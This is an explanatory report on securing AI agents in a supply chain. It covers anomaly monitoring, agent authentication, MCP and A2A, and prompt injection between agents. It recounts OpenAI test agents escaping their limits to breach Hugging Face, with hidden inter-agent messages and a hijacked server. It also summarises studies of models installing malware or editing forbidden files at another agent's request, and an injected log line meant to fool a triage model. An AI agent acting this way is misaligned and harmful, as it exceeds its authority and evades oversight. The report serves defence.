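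A tripwire is something that no legitimate task should use, so almost any use of it is suspicious. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the malicious prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. The manufacturer could leave a fake database password on the order receiver's machine and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries to log in with it. A backup program might copy the password but would never log in with it, so false alarms should be very rare. The tripwire won't detect an intruder who never tries the password, so the manufacturer still needs its other sensors.

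### What counts as normal for an agent

Anomaly detection has long done better in research than in use. Sommer and Paxson examined why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that harmless events are often unusual, so an analyst has to work out whether each alarm points to something harmful. Researchers also lacked realistic public data, so a good laboratory score was weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a live network. Sommer and Paxson thought the method could still be useful, and they advised using it for narrow, well-defined tasks.

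An agent probably makes parts of intrusion detection harder. A conventional import program opens the same files in the same order each time. The purchasing agent may write a new script for every price list, and if the first attempt fails, it may search through folders or try other tools, as an intruder would. A new model version or gradual drift could also make last month's baseline useless.

Other parts of the deployment are more predictable. The order receiver is an ordinary program, so its baseline should be fairly stable. Even the agent uses a limited set of accounts, tools and outside addresses, though it may use them in a different order every day. The manufacturer will probably get fewer false alarms if it watches for logins to new accounts rather than unusual shell commands.

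### When containment hides the agent

A virtual machine that contains an agent can also hide the agent's activity from security software on the host. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which appears to EDR software on the user's computer as a single process whose contents it can't inspect.

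For now, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards and acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If the manufacturer collected these logs once an hour, an attack could run for up to an hour before any detector could flag it. EDR software that could detect the attack might stop the program within seconds.

The firm could put a sensor inside the virtual machine, but an intruder who gained full control of the machine could switch the sensor off. Anthropic's isolation has a similar weakness, because only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system, where they would survive such a takeover. A sensor inside the machine should therefore send its records out immediately, and a network sensor outside should keep a separate record of the machine's traffic.

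Anthropic has since moved some of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The agent's loop now runs on the user's computer so that Claude can still respond if the virtual machine fails. Local MCP servers run there too, partly because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine. EDR software should be able to monitor these parts like any other program, but the virtual machine no longer isolates them.

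An incident can also go unnoticed because nobody has looked at the right logs. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems. The review left out some sessions and so missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

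### How two companies noticed the July 2026 intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report from August. A port sweep is an attempt to find which network services are listening for connections.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | Signal | What followed |
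|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Agents leaving messages for each other, and forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | A port sweep inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
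| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | An outage of an internal package server | Staff found that agents had taken over the server, and shut it down; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | Several related signals in its security records | It removed the intruder and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual calls to identity services | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |
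| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

None of OpenAI's alarms in the table was triggered by the break-in at Hugging Face. The first three came from earlier episodes, and the alarm on 19 July came from activity that played no part in the break-in. OpenAI discovered the connection only because it investigated that alarm. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

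The two cases were connected about a day after the alarm on 19 July, but a week after the break-in ended and 23 days after the port-sweep alarm. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The manufacturer should agree with its suppliers in advance on whom to contact about an attack, because a supplier could hold the evidence that explains one of the manufacturer's alarms.

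Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Raftari also treats the case as one where the activity was detected but not escalated decisively. Still, the decision on 27 June is hard to judge without knowing how many similar alarms the on-call staff received and how many were harmless. The agents were assigned to exploit security flaws, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the test.

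Hugging Face, the target of the attack, was also slow to notice it. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on the link blog skybrian-links.exe.xyz, quotes the company's later account that the intruder was inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that detection took about three days. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

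### Models that sort alarms

Hugging Face used a language model to triage its security records, separating real signals from daily noise. It then identified the break-in by correlating the remaining signals.

In the example with 1,000,000 events, a triage model would have about 1,010 alarms to read each day. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and discarded 99% of the false ones, it would pass on about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones. Investigating these would take about three hours, instead of 168 for all 1,010, but overall recall would fall from 99% to about 89%. These rates are invented and might be hard for a real model to reach, because another detector has already flagged every harmless event it reads as hostile.

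Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't report the recall, false-alarm rate or detection delay of its own triage model. The case shows that such a system can help find a real intrusion, but not how many intrusions it would miss or how much harmless activity it would flag.

Anthropic has published more complete figures for Claude Code's classifier, which acts before a command runs, so detection isn't delayed. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and an attacker causes one hostile call a month. With 89% recall and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier would probably catch the hostile call, but it would also raise about 120 false alarms a month, or four a day. A person could easily check that many. But Axelsson's warning still applies, because fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real and the person may soon stop taking them seriously.

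OpenAI has greatly expanded its use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what had happened, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that raised an alarm about every agent would also have given more than a day's warning. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model that reviews tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, but the report doesn't state how many harmless actions it would have flagged.

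Models can also speed up the investigation after an alarm. Hugging Face used them to work out the order of events, and which credentials the intruder had touched, from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other firms to choose and test such a model before they need it.

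The log is also untrusted input, because an attacker can influence what it contains. An intruder could add a line telling the triage model to classify everything as harmless. Anthropic similarly concluded from the malicious prompt in Slack that the tools for investigating an attack can themselves be attacked. The manufacturer could let the model rank alarms but not delete them, and have a person check a sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

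### When to stop the agent

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that, instead of acting on every alarm, firms use waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait before responding to a signal. Waiting is risky when the attacker is an automated agent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from a period of four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour. At that pace, an intruder could take about 27 more actions during a ten-minute wait.

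OpenAI has set a stricter rule for its own tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The staff it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued although staff had found agents misusing the package server.

The manufacturer can choose its own threshold by comparing costs. Suppose pausing the agent for an hour costs €200, because buyers have to look up prices themselves, and prevents a loss of €50,000 if the alarm is real. A pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 200/50,000, or 0.4%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real would justify one. But with 1,000 such alarms a day the agent would never run, so the firm has to get rid of most of the false alarms before it can act on the rest.

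## How one agent proves its identity to another

Suppose the purchasing agent sends the supplier's agent order 8812, for 500 bearings at €4.70 each. Orders arrive all day, so the supplier's intrusion detection system is unlikely to flag this one. But anyone can send a message under the manufacturer's name, so the supplier's agent needs proof of the sender's identity before it ships €2,350 worth of bearings.

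The supplier needs to know which program sent the order, which company operates that program, for whom the program is acting, and what it may do. Knowing one of these doesn't establish the others, because a fraudster can run the same agent software as the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's real agent may be acting for a trainee whose spending limit is €500. Authentication proves who sent a message, which identifies the program and the company. Authorization determines what an identified party may do. Delegation connects the two by passing limited authority from a person or agent to another agent.

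### Building a signed order

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The purchasing agent signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, works with small numbers too. The manufacturer multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. It publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the exponent 7 secret. The exponents belong together because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. A standard function, called a hash, reduces the text of the order to a number, say 4. The signature is then

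4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The supplier's agent checks it with the public exponent:

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4

This matches the hash of the order, so the signature is valid. If someone changes 500 bearings to 5,000, the hash changes too, perhaps to 5, and the check fails. To sign the altered order, an attacker would need the secret exponent, which is easy to work out from the factors of 33. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor one with today's computers.

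The signature stops forgery only if the supplier has the right public key. The two companies can exchange keys when they sign their contract. They can also rely on a certificate authority, an organisation that confirms which key belongs to whom.

An attacker who copies the signed order can send it again tomorrow, and the signature will still be valid. To stop this replay, the purchasing agent adds a nonce, a number it uses only once, and an expiry time before it signs. The supplier's agent rejects any order that has expired or whose nonce it has already received. It can delete a nonce once the order expires, so at 1,000 orders a day and a lifetime of five minutes, it has to store only three or four nonces at a time. Alternatively, the supplier's agent can choose a random number and ask the purchasing agent to sign it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, the toolkit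 uses such a challenge when two agents first make contact.

An order needs an order number as well as a nonce. If the connection drops and the purchasing agent resends the order, the new message has a new nonce, so the supplier can recognize the duplicate, and avoid shipping twice, only by the repeated order number.

Suppose a second supplier also accepts the manufacturer's signed orders. The first supplier could forward the order to the second, which would see a valid signature and a nonce it had never received. The purchasing agent can prevent this reuse by naming the recipient in the text it signs.

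All of this proves that the purchasing agent sent this order to this supplier, but it doesn't stop the agent from ordering 50,000 bearings. To limit the agent's authority, the manufacturer signs a delegation record stating that the agent may order part 6204 for a certain buyer, up to €3,000, until Friday. The supplier's agent also checks this signature and rejects any order that exceeds the agent's authority.

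### Hardy's confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains why identity isn't enough without delegated authority. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could give it the name of a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

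The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler had permission to write to the billing file. The customer didn't have that permission, but nothing checked for it. Hardy's remedy was to make the customer hand over the right to write to a file along with the file's name. A customer who lacked that right for the billing file couldn't have passed it on.

The purchasing agent can become the same kind of deputy. If the company lets it place orders of up to €10,000, a trainee with a €500 limit can ask for €9,000 worth of bearings and get them. Authenticating the agent better wouldn't help, because the supplier already knows which agent is calling. To prevent this, the order has to carry the trainee's authority, with its €500 limit, instead of the agent's.

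Another version arises when an MCP server connects many client programs to an outside service, such as online storage, under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may not ask for approval again. An attacker can then register a client, get the user to click a link and use the earlier approval to obtain access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a server to ask the user about each newly registered client.

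### Certificates that identify a program

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind https addresses, usually authenticates only the server. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. This stops forgery and replay within the connection, but it doesn't give the supplier a signed order. If the companies later disagree about the quantity, the supplier has only its own records.

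An agent can prove its identity with a certificate defined by SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. The certificate would give the purchasing agent a name such as `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing-agent`. SPIRE, the standard's reference software, checks the machine and the process before it issues a certificate, so nobody has to store a password in the agent's files. Certificates expire after an hour by default, which limits how long a stolen key can be used.

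Once the two companies have exchanged the keys for checking each other's certificates, the name identifies the program, and its first part identifies the company. The name doesn't include the buyer or a spending limit, and it stays the same whether the agent is following a buyer's request or an instruction hidden in an email.

### Tokens that name the buyer and the agent

OAuth, the standard that lets one program use an account at another without its password, can supply the missing parts. In OAuth, an authorization server issues a token, which the program presents with each request. An extension from 2020, token exchange, lets the purchasing agent trade the buyer's token for one that names both the buyer and the agent. The contents could look like this:

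```json
{"iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
 "sub": "buyer-17",
 "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"},
 "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
 "exp": 1791374700,
 "jti": "c41e9a",
 "authorization_details": [
   {"type": "order", "part": "6204", "max_total": "3000.00"}]}
```

The manufacturer's login system (`iss`) issues and signs the token. The token identifies the buyer (`sub`), the agent acting for the buyer (`act`) and the recipient (`aud`). It also contains an expiry time in seconds since 1970 (`exp`) and a unique identifier (`jti`). The last field, from another OAuth extension, holds the spending limit.

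Token exchange also permits a token without the `act` field, in which case the supplier can't tell the agent from the buyer. If the purchasing agent hands part of the job to a shipping agent, a new token can list both agents, one nested inside the other. Under the standard, recipients are to base their decision only on the buyer and the current agent, so the list of earlier agents can help an investigator but doesn't limit what the shipping agent may do.

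Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. The login system's signature stops an attacker from forging a token but not from using a stolen one before it expires. Extensions can tie a token to the agent's private key, so a thief would need the key as well. The token doesn't contain the order, so a firm that wants lasting proof of the quantity still needs the agent to sign the order.

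### What MCP requires

The purchasing agent might check the supplier's stock through an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, dated 28 July 2026, and makes authorization optional. Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP "should" follow the specification, a strong recommendation in standards language. Programs that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly should instead take their credentials from their local settings.

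On a server that follows the rules, the agent's first request fails, and the reply indicates where to find the authorization server. The agent's program opens a browser page where the buyer logs in and approves access. The program then receives a token and sends it with every later request.

The strictest requirements concern which server a token is meant for. The agent's program must name the MCP server when it requests the token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. The server also must not pass the agent's token on to other systems, so it needs a separate token to get data from the supplier's warehouse system. However, naming the MCP server restricts the token only if the authorization server supports this. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still widely fail to name the server or check the token, although MCP has required them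 to name the server since June 2025.

Another rule covers agents that use several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one server may trick the agent's program into handing over a login code from a legitimate server. When a reply includes the issuer's name, the program must now compare it with the expected name. Authorization servers "should" include the name but are not yet required to, though the project expects to make this mandatory.

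In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) presents the July revision as a response to tokens accepted by the wrong service and to confused deputies. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six changes to authorization and finds that they apply established OAuth practice to agents without introducing new concepts. That should reassure a firm that already runs OAuth, because its existing login system can handle much of the authorization.

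Long tasks are harder to fit into this scheme. When the agent needs another permission, MCP advises its program to request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This avoids repeated logins, but the agent's authority grows as it works. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't correct for this, because it doesn't track which credentials an agent holds or revoke them between tasks. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that keeps an email token during a later task that doesn't need it. An attacker who takes over the agent during the later task also gets access to the email. Microsoft suggests short-lived credentials, and the manufacturer could issue a separate one for each order.

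According to DEV Community's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), an extension from June lets a company's login system give an employee access to every approved MCP server at login. This removes the consent pages but can also broaden access, so the company has to choose its list of approved servers carefully.

### What A2A requires

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents describe themselves and exchange tasks, suits the order itself better. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The supplier's agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts. The purchasing agent reads the card and includes its own credentials in every request. It has to obtain those credentials outside the protocol, and the card must not contain them (Red Hat,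 2025).

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to authenticate every request using the methods listed on their Agent Card, and to encrypt connections in production. The server's developers decide what each caller may do. For example, a supplier has to write its own rule to let a purchasing agent order bearings but not read other customers' orders.

An attacker might copy the supplier's card and change only the address, so that the manufacturer's orders go to the attacker. A signature on the card can prevent this. The supplier's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and then signs it. The purchasing agent's software puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature. Suppliers don't have to sign their cards, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

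Ghumare (2026) argues in *A2A v1.0* that signing a card protects its integrity but doesn't establish identity. This is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, which promotes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". A card can include a web address for the key that verifies it, so an attacker can write a false card, sign it with a new key and link to that key, and the signature will be valid. A valid signature identifies the supplier only if the manufacturer already knows which key is the supplier's. A2A has no standard registry where the manufacturer could look this up, so the safest source is probably the contract between the two companies.

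The signature also covers only the card, not the messages that follow. Suppose the supplier's agent can't start a special production run without the buyer's approval. It can pause the task and ask for approval, and if the purchasing agent is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. The specification recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because the agents in the chain could each read a credential sent back through them. Ghumare adds that the pause itself authorizes nothing, and that an agent shouldn't reuse the approval for later messages.

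| | MCP, July 2026 revision | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of callers | Optional | Required, by the methods on the server's card |
| Recipient named in the token | Required if the server follows the authorization rules | Depends on the login method |
| Short-lived tokens | Recommended | Depends on the login method |
| Signed agent card | Not part of MCP's authorization rules | Optional |
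| Limits on what a caller may do | Each server defines its own permissions | Each server defines its own rules |
| Token that names both buyer and agent | Not specified | Not specified |

Neither protocol specifies how a token should name both the buyer and the agent. Companies can add this with token exchange, but the manufacturer and the supplier have to agree on what the fields mean.

### Whether an agent should have its own identity

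An agent could log in as its user or have its own account. Anthropic's Claude Cowork gives each session a limited token, but the company treats the wider question of which approach to use as open and suggests that the answer may be "a blend of the two".

If the purchasing agent logs in as the buyer, the company doesn't need a new set of permissions, and the trainee's €500 limit applies automatically. This removes the confused deputy problem for spending. But the buyer can probably do many things that the task doesn't require, such as reading personal mail and approving invoices, and the agent could do them too. The logs wouldn't show whether the buyer or the agent placed an order. To stop the agent, the company might have to lock out the buyer.

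With its own identity, the agent can have much narrower permissions, and the company can revoke them without affecting anyone else. The agent can also reorder stock at night, when no buyer is logged in. The logs distinguish the agent's orders from the buyer's, which helps investigators after an incident. But an agent that serves twenty buyers needs enough authority for all of them, which makes it a confused deputy unless something also checks who made each request.

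A mixture names both parties and allows only what both may do. Suppose the trainee may buy any part for up to €500, and the agent may buy only bearings, for up to €10,000. Together they may buy only bearings, for up to €500. This prevents a hidden instruction in a supplier's email from making the agent use the trainee's access to invoices, and it prevents the trainee from using the agent's higher limit.

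The mixture seems best for work a particular person requested. The overnight reorder has no buyer to name, so the agent needs its own identity and a fixed limit. MCP allows both arrangements, since its rules cover clients that act for a user and clients that act on their own behalf.

The supplier may not need the buyer's name. It mainly needs to know that the manufacturer will pay, so the manufacturer could check the trainee's limit internally and send the supplier a token that names only the company, the agent and the maximum amount. This also avoids giving the supplier a list of the manufacturer's staff. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Better Identity Coalition, which sent the US government comments on agents, considers managing the link between human and software identities critical to keeping agents' purchases secure.

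### Standards that are still drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described the idea on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for November.

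NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as a possibility, with a draft project description to come. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The manufacturer therefore can't yet buy a product that meets a NIST standard for agent identity. In a post based on the comments, NIST notes that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades, and it recommends building on existing standards. This agrees with Tabata's view of MCP.

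MCP's rules also build on two unfinished drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The first is OAuth 2.1, which the July revision cites at version 13. The second, cited at version 00, covers the newer way that MCP recommends for a client program to identify itself, in which the program gives a web address that hosts its description. MCP has deprecated the older method, in which a program registers itself with each authorization server, and keeps it only for compatibility. Developers who follow MCP today may have to change their software when the drafts change.

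*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft specifically for agents, proposes agent cards that reveal only selected fields. With such a card, the supplier's agent could prove that it may sell bearings without revealing its other skills. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit, not an IETF standard. This one was due to expire on 1 September 2026 unless renewed.

### How many agents authenticate, and what it costs

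Nobody seems to have measured what share of deployed agents authenticate each other. Developers' guides repeat the claim that 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth. Even if this is right, the other 91.5% aren't necessarily open to everyone, because a server can require a fixed key instead, and a server on a programmer's own machine may not need a login. Internet scans of exposed servers don't show what share of agents authenticate each other either.

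Authentication adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. Microsoft says a signature check in its toolkit typically takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, the first handshake between two agents 10 to 50, a policy check less than 0.1, a trust score lookup less than 1, and the network 1 to 10. In a negotiation with one handshake and 20 messages, these steps would add at most 50 + 20 × 14.1 = 332 milliseconds. A language model often takes longer than that to write a single message. These figures come from Microsoft, not an independent test, and the network time between two companies could be longer, but the total would have to be many times higher before a buyer noticed it.

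Running the system probably takes more effort. Somebody has to issue keys, replace them, revoke stolen ones and agree with each supplier on names and limits. The two companies' software may also support different versions of A2A. Ghumare reports that A2A's JavaScript package reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Microsoft's toolkit begins agent names with `did:mesh` in Python and .NET, but with `did:agentmesh` in TypeScript, Rust and Go. A rule written for one prefix doesn't match the other, so the manufacturer's policy engine could fail to apply its rule for the supplier's agent even though the agent's signature is valid.

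## When an authenticated agent sends a false or harmful message

The supplier ships the 500 bearings in order 8812, and its agent prepares an invoice to the manufacturer for €2,350. An attacker has added a fake notice from the supplier's bank to the documents the agent reads, and it lists a new account number. The agent copies that number into the invoice, signs the invoice and sends it.

The manufacturer's software checks the message. The signature matches the key in the contract, the nonce is new, and the message names the manufacturer as its recipient and hasn't expired. The supplier's agent is allowed to send invoices, and the order number, quantity and price match the company's records. Every check correctly succeeds because the supplier's real agent sent the invoice. If the manufacturer pays, the attacker gets the money. The signature helps only afterwards, as proof that the false account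 number came from the supplier.

Email has the same weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, point out that messages from hijacked accounts can pass technical checks on the sender.

### Three meanings of trust

The manufacturer can trust a sender's identity, competence or intentions. A signature is evidence only of identity, while a record of correct answers is evidence of competence. An agent's intentions are mostly those of whoever controls it, and they are the hardest to establish because a dishonest party can behave honestly for as long as that benefits it.

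In the invoice case, the supplier is honest and its identity is certain, but its agent failed to recognize a forgery. A single trust score can hide such a weakness. If the manufacturer rates the agent 1.0 for identity, 0.9 for intentions and 0.2 for spotting forgeries, the average is 0.7. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines several dimensions of trust with a generalized mean, which for three ratings is

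((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = −5 it gives about 0.25, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest rating, 0.2. A low p suits payments because one weakness is enough to lose the money.

### Requests from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether models obey another agent when they would refuse a person. The researchers gave agents built on 18 models access to a command line and tried to get each one to install malware. The request came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models installed the malware at least once when the request came from the user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

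A model counted as vulnerable if even one of six prompts worked, so these totals don't show how often each model ran the malware. Claude 4 Opus ran it for two of the six prompts when they came from a user and for five when they came through another agent. Llama 4 rose from none to four, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from six to four. Overall, the attack worked in about 74% of model and prompt combinations through a user, 58% through a document and 81% through another agent.

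The requests also differed in wording. The user's prompt and the document added suspicious demands to the command, such as acting without asking for confirmation, while the other agent passed on the command alone. Some models may have reacted to the wording rather than to who was asking.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models. They gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then with a second copy of the same model to which the first could delegate the work. The delegating copy was also under pressure to finish, such as a deadline. In a third test, the second copy had simulated tools. The table gives the number of tasks out of 49.

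| Model | Alone: completed the harmful task | In a pair: second copy fully carried out its instructions | In a pair with tools: made a malicious tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 | 32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Delegation made DeepSeek and Qwen much worse and Claude better. But the middle column overstates the harm because it includes instructions that the first copy had already cleaned up. GPT-5 passed on a clearly harmful instruction in only one task, so a judge model had classed as safe at least 17 of the 18 instructions its second copy carried out. Some of these were probably still harmful, since GPT-5's pairs made malicious calls in 17 tasks once they had tools.

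Agents may comply for reasons other than trust in fellow agents. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent that always refused when working alone but almost never inside a multi-agent system, and suggests that splitting a task into small steps hides its purpose. An agent that receives only the instruction "pay €2,350 to this account" has little reason to be suspicious. Status may matter too. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents assigned a lower status complied with unsafe requests more often.

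Some of the latest models resist a bad example from another agent. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software repairs in which one test could pass only if they edited a file they had been told not to touch. In 104 runs the models learned that another agent had edited the file, and in none of those runs did they edit it themselves. A forged message granting permission led to edits in 3 of 52 runs, two by Sol and one by Gemini, which then reversed its edit. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because no model had more than seven runs in any one setting and the other agent set an example but didn't ask for anything.

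### How instructions and errors spread

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that conventional programs exchange messages but rarely treat text from another program as a new policy to follow. A language model may do so, which lets an attacker write an instruction that also tells the agent to repeat it in its own messages. Each agent that obeys then passes the instruction to the next.

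*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which one manipulated image, given to one agent, spread to more than a million others. If every infected agent infects one more in each round, this takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. The attacker doesn't need access to the agents' connections, since infected agents pass the instruction on in their normal messages. Agents that exchange only order numbers and prices would be much harder to infect this way. Agents can also communicate through shared services that no identity system covers, and Zhang notes that agents in the July 2026 intrusion used unintended channels.

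Ordinary mistakes also spread between agents. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a second agent the evidence for a question, with or without a first agent's answer. They tested five models as the second agent on five benchmarks. Of 2,667 questions that the second agent could answer correctly alone, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing the first agent's message. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and benchmark. The researchers examined 82 of these errors and found that 77 repeated the first agent's wrong answer.

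The messages also corrected many answers that the second agent would have got wrong, so discarding them all would be a mistake. Removing the first agent's message lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points when that agent was right, but raised it by only 1.7 to 10.9 points when it was wrong. For a filter to improve accuracy overall, at least about 66% of the messages it removes must be wrong on one benchmark, and about 94% on another.

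The study covers a single hand-over, but errors could build up along a longer chain. Suppose each agent turns 2% of correct answers into wrong ones. If each agent has no evidence of its own and copies every error it receives, 9.6% of answers are wrong after five agents (1 − 0.98⁵). If each agent can check the evidence and copies only 32% of the errors it receives, the rate levels off at about 2.9%. Giving every agent the original price list may therefore be more useful than adding another agent to review the last agent's summary.

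### Output that comes from "us"

A firm may have its main agent use a sub-agent to read suppliers' mail and return only the facts. Anthropic notes that this can keep untrusted text away from the main agent, but warns that it also creates a new route for prompt injection if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results because it came from "us". The manufacturer's main agent might treat an account number in an outside email as suspect, but the same number would seem to come from inside the company if its own sub-agent reported that "the supplier's account has changed".

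Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that a label alone can have this effect. In their benchmark, a main agent works with four sub-agents, one of which has a risky goal. They tested eight main models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in 16 systems. When they swapped the labels showing which sub-agents came from the main agent's own model family in some tasks, the main agent obtained the risky sub-agent's response nearly three times as often. In one run, the main agent let a sub-agent with a false family label run a disk cleaner that deleted every cache folder, while the sub-agent that really was from its family only inspected the script.

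When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the main agents still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average. Such cases were uncommon, with 760 recorded in 27,826 runs. Kimi K3's rate was 92.0% in one system, but that system had the lowest final harm score of all 16, so a system with a high rate isn't necessarily the most dangerous overall.

Hiding the sub-agents' identities from the main agent was the most consistently helpful of three defences. The manufacturer can still use identity to control access, because the program that runs the loop can check who sent a message and then remove the name before the model reads it.

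### Treating messages as data

The purchasing agent should treat another agent's message as information to evaluate, not as an instruction. Telling the model to do this isn't enough. Gong and colleagues relabelled messages as "unverified tool output" and found no significant change in how often the messages overrode correct answers. Explicitly telling the model to prioritize the evidence didn't help either. When Ying and colleagues told the second copy to decline harmful tasks, the number of instructions it fully carried out fell from 38 to 33 for DeepSeek and rose from 18 to 19 for GPT-5.

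A program can enforce the distinction by accepting only fixed fields, such as an order number, an amount and an account, and discarding the rest. A narrow tool has a similar effect. When Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool meant only for testing network connections, the attack through another agent failed on all three models they tried. It failed because the models extracted the network address and left out the malicious command. The attack worked again on all three when they used a file-search tool that could also run other programs.

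Fixed fields would keep out the supplier's remark that a buyer has approved all future orders, but not the false bank account, which is a valid number in the right field.

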